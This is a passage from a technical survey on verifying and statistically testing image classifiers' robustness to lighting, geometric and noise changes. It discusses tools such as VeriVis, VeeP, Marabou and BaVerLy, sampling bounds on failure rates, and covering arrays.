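| Contrast | Only if the program rounds down |
| Rotation, scale, shear | Only with the exact switching points and no blending of pixels |

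To test contrast changes, VeriVis uses gains of the form m/n, where m and n are pixel values, because a gain of m/n turns a pixel of value n into exactly m. The smallest such gain above 1 is 255/254, about 1.0039. In the two-pixel example, a gain of 1 gives (150, 200) and a gain of 1.0039 gives (151, 201). VeriVis therefore misses the image (150, 201), which appears at a gain of 1.003. If the program rounds down, every new image begins exactly at one of these fractions, so the list is complete. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, the tester can catch the missed images by testing one gain between each pair of neighbouring switching points.

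For rotation, the published algorithm picks a random angle from those that move a given pixel to a given new position. Suppose that pixel A moves at 1.0° and pixel B at 1.1°, in a range from 0° to 2°. Rotating by an angle between these produces an image in which only A has moved. For each pixel, the algorithm picks one angle before the move and one after, so it tests this image only if A's second angle or B's first falls between 1.0° and 1.1°. If it picks angles uniformly, the chance is about 18%. Elsewhere the paper calculates the exact angles at which pixels cross grid lines, and testing at each of these could cover all the images.

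Even then, the count holds only if each pixel of the rotated image copies one original pixel. Image software commonly blends neighbouring pixels to avoid jagged edges. Blended values change gradually with the angle, so their rounded values change at many more angles than the count includes.

The objection therefore holds for the published procedure when it is applied to contrast and most geometric changes, but not for enumeration in general. The missing images usually differ little from tested ones, and a model will often give the same result for both, but a proof must cover the missing images too.

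Kouvaros and Lomuscio's tool, Venus, turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. The conditions describe the image change, the network and a wrong answer. If a solver shows that no values satisfy them all, the network is robust over the range. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested a network with 1,481 nodes on 100 handwritten digits that it classified correctly, with a limit of 200 seconds per digit.

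The solver decided only 5 of the 100 cases for shifts of up to one pixel, although that range contains just nine whole-pixel shifts and running the network on all of them takes almost no time. Part of the difficulty may come from an extra layer that changes every pixel independently to represent shifts by a fraction of a pixel. If the lighting tests also included this layer, it would help explain why at most 2 of the 100 digits were robust even to very small lighting changes.

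### Proving a continuous range

Proof is useful when the list of images is infinite or too long to test. Most verification programs accept a separate lower and upper bound for each input value. A tester could describe a brightness range this way, but the bounds would also allow one pixel to brighten while its neighbour darkens. As with the linear classifier earlier, a model can fail on those combinations and still withstand every true brightness shift.

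The usual remedy, similar to verification through a generator, is to add a layer in front of the network so that the program has to consider one number instead of thousands. For brightness, the layer takes one input, β, and adds it to every pixel of the photograph, which is held fixed. For contrast, it takes one input, c, and computes m + c(x − m) for each pixel x.

The program then calculates bounds on the model's scores over the whole range. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the proof is complete. If it isn't, the model may have a real failure, or the bounds may be too loose. The program can then divide the range into smaller pieces and try again.

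Here is one such split. A classifier receives two pixels, 0.7 and 0.2, and computes

p = max(0, 0.7 + β) and q = max(0, 0.2 + β).

It outputs "sign" if its score, p − q, is above zero. The brightness shift β runs from −0.3 to 0.3, and the program calculates the bounds on p and q separately:

| Range of β | Possible p | Possible q | Lowest score by these bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
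| −0.3 to 0 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

Over the whole range, the lower bound on the score is below zero, so it proves nothing. It combines the smallest p, which occurs at β = −0.3, with the largest q, which occurs at β = 0.3, and no single image has both. After one split, the lower bound is 0.2 on each half, so the classifier outputs "sign" at every setting. Further splits would bring the bound closer to the true minimum of 0.4, but they aren't needed to prove this.

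A large network requires splitting the range into many more pieces. Pieces that are too big waste time because their proofs fail, while if the pieces are too small, the program spends hours proving them separately when it could have covered several together.

### Choosing the size of each piece

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, developed VeeP, which uses the results on earlier pieces to choose the size of the next one. An existing verification program does the actual proofs. VeeP works as follows:

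1. It starts with very small pieces. In one example, the first covers brightness shifts from 0 to 0.0001, and the second covers the next 0.001.
2. After each attempt, it records the time and the margin, which is the lowest possible score of the right answer minus the highest possible score of any other.
3. It fits one curve to predict how the margin shrinks as a piece grows, and another to predict how much of the range the program can prove per second.
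4. It chooses the piece that should prove the most range per second while keeping the margin above zero. In the example, the third piece is 0.0028 wide.
5. If a proof fails, it tries a smaller piece. If a piece only 0.00001 wide fails, it stops and assumes that there is a real failure within it.

The speed curve has the form αδe^(−βδ), where δ is the width of the piece and α and β are fitted numbers. Verifying a very small piece covers little of the range, while the time to verify a large piece grows exponentially with its width. The curve peaks at δ = 1/β, so VeeP chooses that width if the predicted margin allows it.

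Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen first searched a grid of settings for the smallest change that made each model fail, then measured how much of the distance to that failure they could prove safe. They compared VeeP with repeated halving, which attempts the whole range first and splits it in two after every failed proof:

| Network | Change | First known failure | Proved by VeeP | Proved by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
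| ResNetTiny, 311,000 neurons | Brightness | 0.42 | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min |
| ResNetTiny | Hue | 3.36 | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min |
| ResNetTiny | Brightness and contrast | 0.30 | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min |
| AlexNetTiny, 444,000 neurons | Brightness | 0.22 | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min |
| AlexNetTiny | Hue | 0.99 | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min |
| AlexNetTiny | Lightness | 0.16 | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min |
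| AlexNet, 600,000 neurons | Brightness | 0.42 | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min |

The times are per-image averages over 10 images for AlexNet and 50 for the other networks. Most runs used one NVIDIA A100 graphics card with a limit of 90 minutes, but runs on AlexNet and runs that combined brightness with contrast used eight cards and up to three hours. Checking brightness alone took between half a minute and four minutes on the smallest networks in the study, which had 50,000 to 88,000 neurons.

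A result of 100% means that VeeP proved the range almost up to the first known failure. A fragile model that fails at a shift of 0.01 could also score 100%, so the size of the range matters more than the percentage. The ResNet and AlexNet models were trained adversarially, and the study does not show how VeeP would perform on networks of this size with ordinary training.

Enumeration takes far less computation for some of these cases. On an 8-bit image, brightness shifts up to 0.42 produce only 107 new pictures, which AlexNet could classify in seconds, whereas VeeP needed more than two hours on eight cards. VeeP's proof is stronger because it also covers unrounded values. That matters if the software changes the image after converting it to decimals, or if the tester wants to combine the brightness shift with another change whose settings can't all be listed.

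### The Airbus runway classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem applied these methods to a prototype that recognises objects around a taxiing aircraft. It classifies each image as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The images came from videos of real taxiing and were reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. The network had about 8,000 neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products.

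They tested three families with the verification program Marabou:

- Brightness adds the same number, up to 0.5 in either direction, to every pixel.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey value of 0.2585 by a factor c. The widest range runs from 0.1 to 1.9.
- Noise lets every pixel change independently, by up to 0.2.

They also tested brightness and noise together. The program lets the photograph's pixels vary within the noise bound and adds the brightness shift to all of them. Contrast is harder to combine with noise because it multiplies each pixel by the contrast factor, and Marabou handles only linear operations. Either the pixel or the contrast factor therefore has to stay fixed, and each photograph needs its own version of the network.

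#### Saving queries with monotonicity

Five noise bounds and six brightness bounds, both including zero, give 30 combinations for each image. Elboher and colleagues avoided most of the proofs by using monotonicity. The range of shifts up to 0.3 contains the range up to 0.2, so a model that withstands all shifts in the larger range also withstands all those in the smaller one, and any failure in the smaller range is also a failure in the larger one.

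The search begins with the smallest brightness bound and the largest noise bound. If Marabou finds a failure, the model also fails at that noise bound with every larger brightness bound, so the search moves to the next lower noise bound. If Marabou proves robustness, the proof also covers every smaller noise bound at that brightness bound, so the search moves to the next higher brightness bound. Each definite answer settles the rest of a row or column, so a five-by-six grid needs at most 10 queries.

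In practice, the search used about 12 queries per image, because no other results can be deduced from a query that times out. It made 13,231 queries in total and deduced 59% of the results without running Marabou. For the contrast perturbation, which has only one parameter, a binary search deduced 62%.

This shortcut applies to nested ranges, not to individual settings. A model that fails at exactly +0.2 may pass at exactly +0.3, as the irregular brightness failures in VeriVis suggest. A tester enumerating individual settings must therefore check every image, even if a stronger or weaker one has passed.

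Monotonicity also provides a quick check of published results. In the study by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 7 of 100 digits were robust to shrinking by any factor from 2 to 9. Those 7 must also be robust for factors from 2 to 7, but the table lists none as robust for that range and only 5 as undecided. Either the table has an error or the tests did not use the same digits.

#### Results for light and noise

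Elboher and colleagues proved robustness for the following shares of images:

| Bound | Brightness, of 1,097 images | Contrast, of 1,145 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.4 | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| 0.5 | 87.3% | 73.3% |

For contrast changes, the share fell to 21.0% at a bound of 0.9. Equal bounds in the two columns aren't equally difficult tests because the units differ. A brightness bound of 0.5 adds as much as half the pixel scale, while a contrast bound of 0.5 multiplies differences by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

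Noise was by far the greatest weakness. At a bound of 0.05, Marabou proved 235 of the 1,097 images robust (21.4%), found failures for 325, and left 537 undecided, so the true share of robust images is between 21.4% and 70.4%. At 0.1, it proved 14 images robust and found failures for 829.

Results were worse for noise than for brightness partly because of how the two are defined. Independent pixel changes include every brightness shift of the same size, so at equal bounds a model can never do better on noise than on brightness. The informative result is how large the gap is. The noise here is also the most harmful pattern that Marabou can find, whereas random camera noise tends to average out. Elboher and colleagues relate the result to sensor noise, but a test with measured noise would be much better evidence for that link.

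The brightness results have their own limitation because the published formula doesn't clip pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Darkening by 0.5 gives any pixel below 0.5 a negative value, whereas a camera would record black. The clipped picture is generally outside the set that the proof covers, so for large shifts a proof may cover impossible images and leave out the real ones. Adding the clipping to the new layer would solve this, but it would add extra non-linear steps for every pixel.

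Combining brightness shifts with noise could also solve the rounding problem described above. A photograph taken in different light can differ from an edited copy by one grey level per pixel, or about 0.004. A proof for brightness shifts with a noise bound of 0.004 would cover these differences. The smallest non-zero noise bound in the study was 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, much more than this requires.

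Brightness queries without noise took 45 to 84 seconds on average. At a noise bound of 0.05, a successful proof took about 5 minutes, and at 0.1 about 31 minutes. Elboher and colleagues allowed up to 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image. They excluded the 48 images that exceeded their limits from the brightness and noise results. They plan to use a version of Marabou that produces a proof for another program to check, since a bug in the verification program could otherwise lead to a false guarantee.

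### Rotations and other geometric changes

For a rotation with blended pixels, another approach is to bound how fast the margin can change with the angle. The margin is again the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any other. If it changes by at most L per degree, then a margin of M at one angle guarantees the right answer at every angle less than M / L degrees away. L is called a Lipschitz constant.

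Suppose that L is 0.5 per degree and the range runs from −2° to 2°:

| Angle tested | Margin | Distance covered each way | Angles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1° | 0.70 | 1.4° | −2.4° to 0.4° |
| 1° | 0.35 | 0.7° | 0.3° to 1.7° |
| 1.9° | 0.20 | 0.4° | 1.5° to 2.3° |

The three intervals overlap and together cover the whole range, so three runs are enough. If a margin is small, the tester has to test more angles nearby.

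Finding L is the difficult part. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pixel at the middle of one side moves about two pixels per degree of rotation. If it lies on a sharp edge, its brightness can go from black to white in about half a degree. The network may then amplify this change in each layer. A guaranteed limit for the whole network is often so large that it requires an impractical number of runs. A limit estimated from sampled angles is smaller and works for a model whose internals are secret, but the result is no longer a proof, because the score may change faster between the samples.

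The method also requires the image to change smoothly. If the program copies the nearest pixel instead of blending, the image jumps at certain angles and no finite L exists, so the tester should use enumeration instead. With more parameters, such as rotation together with two shifts, the intervals become boxes, and the number of boxes needed can grow very quickly.

The 2026 test of an aircraft's camera system under roll and *Abstract Rendering* (2025), both described earlier, also treat the range as a whole. *Abstract Rendering* moves the camera within a three-dimensional scene, which avoids the artificial corners that appear when a program rotates a photograph.

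### Verifying several images together

A tester usually wants results for a whole test set, and the proofs for similar images repeat much of the same work. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a program that reduces this repetition. It groups images that have the same answer and activate similar sets of neurons. It calculates bounds for each image separately up to a middle layer, then combines the bounds for the rest of the network.

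Combining them later helps because the network's internal descriptions of two similar objects are often closer together than their pixels are. If the joint proof succeeds, every image in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one image that may be responsible. BaVerLy checks that image alone and continues with the others, reusing the bounds it has already calculated. It also learns which group size saves the most time, up to four or eight images in the main experiments.

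For sets of 100 images with the same label, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, reducing the average time from 13 hours to 5. In the best case, it reduced the time from 24 hours to 6. It still gives a definite answer for every image, unlike faster programs that stop when their bounds are too loose. On one set with 88 correctly classified digits, BaVerLy proved 69 robust, while the bounding method behind an earlier approach proved only 56.

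These experiments cover only independent pixel changes, on networks of 500 to 7,144 neurons. The network for small colour photographs was just 48% accurate. The same grouping might help with lighting, since darkening often affects similar photographs in similar ways, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not test this.

The studies differ greatly in the size of the models they can handle:

| Study | Method | Models | Time |
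|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* | Enumeration | Full-size image classifiers and commercial services | 1 s to 31 min per image and family on VGG-19 |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio | Proof | 1,481 nodes | 1 to 48 s on average for decided cases |
| Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen | Proof with chosen splits | 50,000 to 600,000 neurons | 0.5 to 162 min per image |
| Elboher and colleagues | Proof with monotonicity | About 8,000 neurons | About 1 min per brightness query, up to 80 h per image |
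| Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen | Proof for groups | 500 to 7,144 neurons | About 1 to 19 h per set of 100 images |

Enumeration scales better to large models because it only has to run them. But a complete rotation test on VGG-19 still takes 12 minutes per image on the same laptop, or about eight days for 1,000 images.

Each of these proofs covers one specific image and a set of changes to it. Proving that 958 Airbus images withstand every brightness shift up to 0.5 guarantees nothing about the next aircraft on the runway, even if it looks much like one of them. The percentage also depends on which images are counted, and the study's figure of 87.3% leaves out the 197 that the model got wrong before any change and the 48 that took too long to check. Worst-case robustness is measured over all 1,342 test images, which makes the proven figure 71.4%. It could rise to at most 75.0%, if all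 48 unfinished images turned out to be robust.

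## Estimating failure rates by sampling

Combining all 15 families in Hendrycks and Dietterich's suite gives about 470 billion conditions, too many to run. The proofs described above only cover networks of up to about 600,000 neurons. For larger libraries and models, a tester can draw inputs and conditions at random, run the model on them and calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. This works for any model the tester can run, but it can't prove that the model never fails.

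### The upper limit after a run without failures

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of all pairs of input and condition. A random pair then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent pairs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact limit is just under 1% for 299 passes and just over 1% for 298. The 95% refers to the procedure, meaning that a model that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 runs.

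| Failure rate | Passes needed to support a lower rate | Chance that 299 runs miss every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 97% |

If a model always fails under certain dark, blurred conditions that make up 0.1% of the library, a random sample of 299 conditions will miss them about three times in four. The tester can still correctly report a failure rate below 1%. Very low failure rates quickly become impractical to verify. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate that establishing a limit of one failure in a billion takes about three billion runs, even if none of them fails.

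The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to runs with failures. One failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, supports a failure rate below 1%. But the tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. If they plan 299 runs, extend to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 9% chance of passing at some point instead of 5%. Stopping at the first failure and rejecting the model does not increase the chance of passing.

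*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses a bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops. The tool applies random rotations, colour shifts or blur to one image until the estimate is precise enough. A sample passes only if every output score moves by less than half the gap between the top two scores. This guarantees an unchanged answer but counts some harmless changes as failures. Being able to stop at any time requires more samples. With the recommended constants, it takes roughly 60,000 passing samples to show with 95% confidence that one image has a failure rate below 1%. Much of that number is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which needs about 15,000 passes even for a fixed number of runs because it doesn't exploit the low variance of rare failures. Ray and Thakkar use a newer bound that does.

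The runs also have to be independent. A tester who tries 100 random conditions on each of ten photographs has 1,000 runs but only ten photographs. If failures depend mainly on the photograph, 1,000 runs without a failure provide little more evidence than ten, for which the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%. Drawing a new photograph for each run is safer.

With a fixed test set, the tester can run each image once under its own random condition. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) allows the Clopper–Pearson bound for fully independent draws but uses Hoeffding's for a fixed set, which gives a limit of 7.1% after 299 runs without a failure. If nothing fails, the lower limit of 1% still holds, because the chance of every run passing is the product of the images' pass rates, and for a given average that product is largest when the rates are equal.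 Both limits apply only to the images in the set.

### Which conditions to draw more often

A failure rate depends on how often the tester draws each condition. Here is a hypothetical model whose failure rate rises as the light fades, with three ways of weighting the same four kinds of lighting:

| Lighting | Failure rate | Equal weights | Hours of use, daytime vehicles | Hours of use, night vehicles |
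|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| Overcast | 0.2% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Dusk | 2% | 25% | 8% | 30% |
| Near darkness | 10% | 25% | 2% | 50% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **3.1%** | **0.47%** | **5.6%** |

With equal weights, the overall failure rate is (0.1 + 0.2 + 2 + 10) / 4 ≈ 3.1%. With weights based on the daytime hours, it is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.47%. The model has about a one-in-four chance of passing all 299 runs if they are drawn from the daytime hours, but almost no chance with equal weights. Weighting by hours of use gives the rate an operator will experience, but only about six of the 299 runs would take place in near darkness. The tester should therefore also sample each kind of lighting separately and report its failure rate.

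Uniform sampling isn't neutral either, because the failure rate depends on the scale used. Suppose a library darkens pictures by a gain between 1 and 0.25, and the model fails below 0.3. If the tester draws the gain uniformly, 6.7% of the samples fail. Over the same range of pictures, drawing uniformly in photographic stops, where each stop halves the light, gives 13%, and drawing uniformly in the gamma-encoded value gives 9.8%.

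Noise distributions with the same nominal size may not be equally strong, so a report needs to give the distribution and its formula. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 under three noise distributions, each with a nominal size of 0.1. The classifier kept its correct answers 61.7% of the time under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values.

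If the tester can settle part of the library by enumeration or proof, only the rest needs sampling. Ray and Thakkar show that if the unsettled part has weight w, bounding the overall failure rate at τ takes about 3w/τ passes within that part, instead of 3/τ over the whole library. For a bound of 0.1%, settling 90% of the library by weight reduces the number of passes needed from 3,000 to 300.

Ray and Thakkar developed this method for ordinary programs. Their tool, DISE, gave a tighter result than plain sampling on 64 of 126 benchmark programs and a looser one on 62. The method helps most when failures are rare and concentrated in one region. It assumes that the tester knows the distribution of inputs exactly, but testers rarely know exactly how hours of use are distributed. For example, an operator who recorded lighting only in summer would have the wrong weights for winter.

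### Failure rates for single inputs

So far, the failure rate has covered inputs and conditions together. A tester can also ask how often the model fails on one particular input, or how many inputs have an acceptably low failure rate. These are three different quantities:

- The overall failure rate is the probability that f(T(x, θ)) ≠ y when the tester draws both the input x and the condition θ at random.
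- The failure rate of one input, r(x), is the same probability with x fixed.
- The share within tolerance is the share of inputs for which r(x) is at most κ (kappa), a tolerance that the tester chooses.

The overall failure rate is the average of r(x) over all inputs, so it can't show how unevenly the failures fall. Suppose that model U fails on every image in 2% of conditions, while model V always fails on two of 100 images and never on the rest:

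| Model | Overall failure rate | Share within a 1% tolerance | Share within a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| U: failures spread evenly | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| V: failures on two images | 2% | 98% | 98% |

Model V looks far better with a tolerance of 1%, and slightly worse with 5%.

With a tolerance of zero, the share is the worst-case robustness defined earlier, which is hard to estimate from a few samples. If a question in Wan and Wang's joint tests fails in ten of its 400 conditions, a random sample of 20 conditions misses all ten about 60% of the time.

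Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed the share within tolerance as a middle way between average and worst-case robustness. They argue that training against the worst case sacrifices too much ordinary accuracy to protect against a few rare changes. *PRBench* shows how far the measures can diverge for two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
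|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Average pass rate under uniform noise of size 0.03 | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Share of images with a failure rate of at most 1% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | 0% | 46.3% |

The two middle rows count only images that the model classified correctly before the noise was added, which favors the model with more initial errors. Multiplying the average pass rate by the accuracy on unaltered images gives 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for adversarial training. This calculation ignores any images that the noise turns from wrong to right. At a noise size of 0.12, it gives 44.6% and 79.5%. For mild noise, the gain from adversarial training doesn't make up for the lost accuracy on unaltered images, although *PRBench* describes the gain as free.

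Zhong, Tian and Ray published an early study of single inputs, *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020). They made versions of each image by randomly rotating it by up to 30° and shifting it by up to three pixels, then measured the share of versions, including the original, that the model classified correctly. They called an image weak if this "neighbor accuracy" fell below a threshold such as 75%. The wrong answers on weak images tended to vary, and these images lay near the boundaries between classes in the model's internal features.

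Zhong and colleagues used these patterns to build two detectors that flag weak images without knowing the correct answer. The first uses the network's internal features, and the second uses only how much the model's answers vary between versions of the same image. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of weak images found. The first detector scored up to 91.4% and the second up to 99.1%, but the first reached only 78.9% for steering models in rain and fog. The second detector misses images for which the model gives the same wrong answer on every version, because those answers don't vary. A threshold of 75% also lets an image count as strong when nearly a quarter of its versions fail.

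### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the share within tolerance depends too much on the tolerance. They propose tower robustness, the probability that the model is right on a randomly perturbed version of a random input. This equals one minus the overall failure rate, and it extends average robustness from a fixed test set to random new inputs. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which the average of the pass rates for single inputs is the overall pass rate.

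Proof results can be compared with sampling results because both give information about the average pass rate. An image with a proof passes under every condition, so the share of proven images is a lower limit on that rate. For example, Elboher and colleagues proved the classifier robust to the brightness shifts on 71.4% of all the Airbus test images, so its average robustness to those shifts on that test set is at least 71.4%, however often each shift occurs.

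For images without a proof, Mu and Lim use an exact binomial test:

1. Draw n random perturbed versions of one image and count the wrong answers, k.
2. Calculate the probability of k or fewer wrong answers if the failure rate were exactly κ. This is the p-value, the sum of C(n, i) κ^i (1 − κ)^(n − i) for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n versions.
3. Accept the image as within tolerance if the p-value is at most α, the permitted chance of wrongly accepting an image.
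4. Repeat for every image and convert the accepted share, A, into a lower limit on tower robustness:

(1 − κ)(A − α) / (1 + α).

By default, κ and α are both 0.1. An image then needs either 22 passes in a row (0.9²² is about 0.098) or 38 runs with only one failure. For 10,000 test images, that is at least 220,000 runs. With both settings at 0.01, each image needs 459 passes, or about 4.6 million runs for the whole set. Mu and Lim don't report how many samples they used, but under their sample-size formula, borderline images account for most of the samples. At the default settings, the formula gives about 32 samples for an image with a failure rate of 1%, 176 for one with 5% and 5,600 for one with 9%.

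They tested six models on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, changing each pixel independently by up to 0.1 in the digits and 8/255 in the photographs. On the photographs, a model trained with the method of Robey and colleagues had the highest lower limit, at over 90.6%. An adversarially trained model came second, at slightly above 80%.

At the default settings, the formula gives at most 0.9 × 0.9 / 1.1, or 73.6%, even if every image passes. A limit of 90.6% requires α to be below 0.05. The formula is also looser than necessary because of a sign error in its derivation. Solving the original equation correctly gives a denominator of 1 − α instead of 1 + α, which raises the maximum at the default settings to 90%.

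Estimating tower robustness directly takes far fewer model runs. The tester can draw 10,000 independent images, alter each one once and count the correct answers. If 9,500 are right, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 94.6%. The binomial test for each image is worthwhile only if the tester wants to know which images are weak, which tower robustness doesn't show.

Mu and Lim are right that tolerances can make scores hard to compare, as models U and V show. They also have a point about small samples. According to them, Robey and colleagues took 100 samples per image and used the plain share that failed. An image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of producing at most one failure in 100 samples, so it will often appear to meet a 1% tolerance. But tower robustness can't distinguish model U from model V. It would be better to report the overall rate together with the distribution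 of single-input rates, so that readers can apply their own tolerance.

Their criticism of *PRoA* is weaker. They say it relies on the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximation that can mislead in small samples. In their example, a model fails twice in 30 runs and the tolerance is 1%. The exact test gives no evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, while the approximation gives a lower bound of 1.53%. These results are consistent, although Mu and Lim treat them as contradictory. An exact test of whether the rate is above 1% gives a p-value of 3.6%, which agrees with the approximation. Besides, the guarantee in *PRoA* is based on its version of Hoeffding's inequality, and the paper uses the Agresti–Coull interval only for comparison.

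### Sampling severity levels

Sampling can also reduce the cost of an accuracy curve. In 2021, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined robustness as the share of a severity range over which accuracy stays above a threshold, here 80%. Their method, ASAP, concentrates its tests where the curve might cross the threshold:

1. It measures accuracy at two severity levels.
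2. It draws two parabolas through these points, one bending up and one bending down, and assumes that the true curve lies between them.
3. If either parabola crosses the threshold, it tests the level halfway between the points and repeats the process on both halves. Otherwise it moves on.

Arcaini and colleagues compared ASAP with a full test of 1,024 levels on handwritten digits and breast cancer images. ASAP took 78–98% less time, and its result was always within two percentage points of the full test's. For brightness changes to the cancer images, ASAP tested 49 levels in 33 minutes and estimated robustness at 57.23%, while the full test took 693 minutes and gave 57.27%. Choosing levels at random gave much more variable results unless the robustness was close to 0% or 100%.

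The error limit holds only if the parabolas bend enough to contain the true curve. For zoomed digits, ASAP's error limit was 0.29 percentage points, but the actual error was 1.72. Testing 41 evenly spaced levels gave the same result as the full test. Doubling the curvature reduced ASAP's error to 0.03 points, but a tester without the full results would not have known to do this. The method also gives every part of the severity range equal weight, so its robustness figure doesn't measure how often the model would fail in use.

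### Random sampling or a search for the worst condition

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next condition, so it can find rare failures much faster than random sampling. But its runs are not a random sample, so the share that fail depends on how well the search finds failures as well as on how prone the model is to them. For example, if a model fails on 0.1% of a library, and a search finds the failing region after 500 runs and spends the next 500 inside it, half of the search's runs fail.

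*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) uses "failure rate" to mean the share of generated changes that cause a wrong detection. It compares PROBE, a search method, with random search on this measure. A higher rate means that the search is better at finding failures, not that the robot fails more often at work.

Random sampling and adversarial search can give very different results for the same model. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* kept 97.6% of its correct answers under mild random noise, but none under the strongest attack. Engineers should search if they want failures to fix, but to check that a model meets a maximum failure rate, they should sample randomly from the conditions it will be used in. If they do both, they should leave the search results out of the random sample, or the estimated failure rate will be too high.

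A failure found by search can still help estimate the overall failure rate. The tester can mark out a region of conditions around the failure, look up how often those conditions occur and draw random samples from the region. A region that accounts for 0.1% of operating hours adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even if the model fails on half of the samples.

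## Predicting results for combinations of perturbations

Random sampling can estimate the failure rate for a whole library, but an engineer may want the model's accuracy under one combination, such as dim light with moderate blur and strong compression. Most libraries contain too many combinations to run each one on a full test set. Testers can instead run a small selection that includes every pair of settings, predict results for larger combinations from results for smaller ones, or search for the combinations that lower accuracy the most.

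### How quickly combinations multiply

The 216 conditions in the earlier example of three families with six levels break down as follows:

| Active changes | Calculation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 families × 5 levels | 15 |
| Two | 3 pairs of families × 5 × 5 levels | 75 |
| Three | 5 × 5 × 5 levels | 125 |

Conditions with all three changes make up 58% of this library. Adding a fourth family raises the total to 1,296 conditions, 87% of which have at least three changes. The number of conditions with at most two changes grows much more slowly. With the 15 families of ImageNet-C, only 2,701 of about 470 billion conditions have at most two changes.

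These counts assume that the program always applies the changes in the same order. If the tester also tries every order, each pair counts twice and each triple six times, so the 216 conditions become 916. To limit this number, *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) included every combination of its chosen changes but only a sample of the possible orders. A tester who applies blur, noise and compression in the order a camera produces them needs only one order for each combination.

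### Covering arrays

A pairwise covering array is a selection of conditions that includes every pair of settings from two different families. To build one for the library above, the tester can number the levels from 0 to 5 and run all 36 combinations of the first two families. In each, the third family's level is the remainder after dividing the sum of the other two levels by 6. For example, levels 4 and 5 add up to 9, so the third level is 3. These 36 conditions contain all 108 pairs of settings. No smaller selection could, because the first two families alone have 36 pairs.

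Each pair occurs exactly once in this selection, so it is also an orthogonal array, meaning that all pairs occur equally often. NIST (2016), the US standards institute, notes that orthogonal arrays don't exist for every set of options, whereas covering arrays always do. For example, no orthogonal array with 36 conditions exists for four families with six levels each, so a covering array needs at least 37.

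Arrays can also cover combinations of three or more settings. In an example from LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, 13 tests cover every combination of three settings among ten on/off options, while testing every combination of all ten options would take 1,024.

The method comes from ordinary software testing. If a program fails whenever two particular settings occur together, a pairwise array will trigger the failure. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) generalises this as the "interaction rule", under which testing all combinations of t settings provides strong assurance if every fault depends on at most t variables. NIST found that each software failure it studied depended on one to six variables. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more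 than 90% of failures, but warns that an array can miss a fault that depends on more settings than the array covers in combination.

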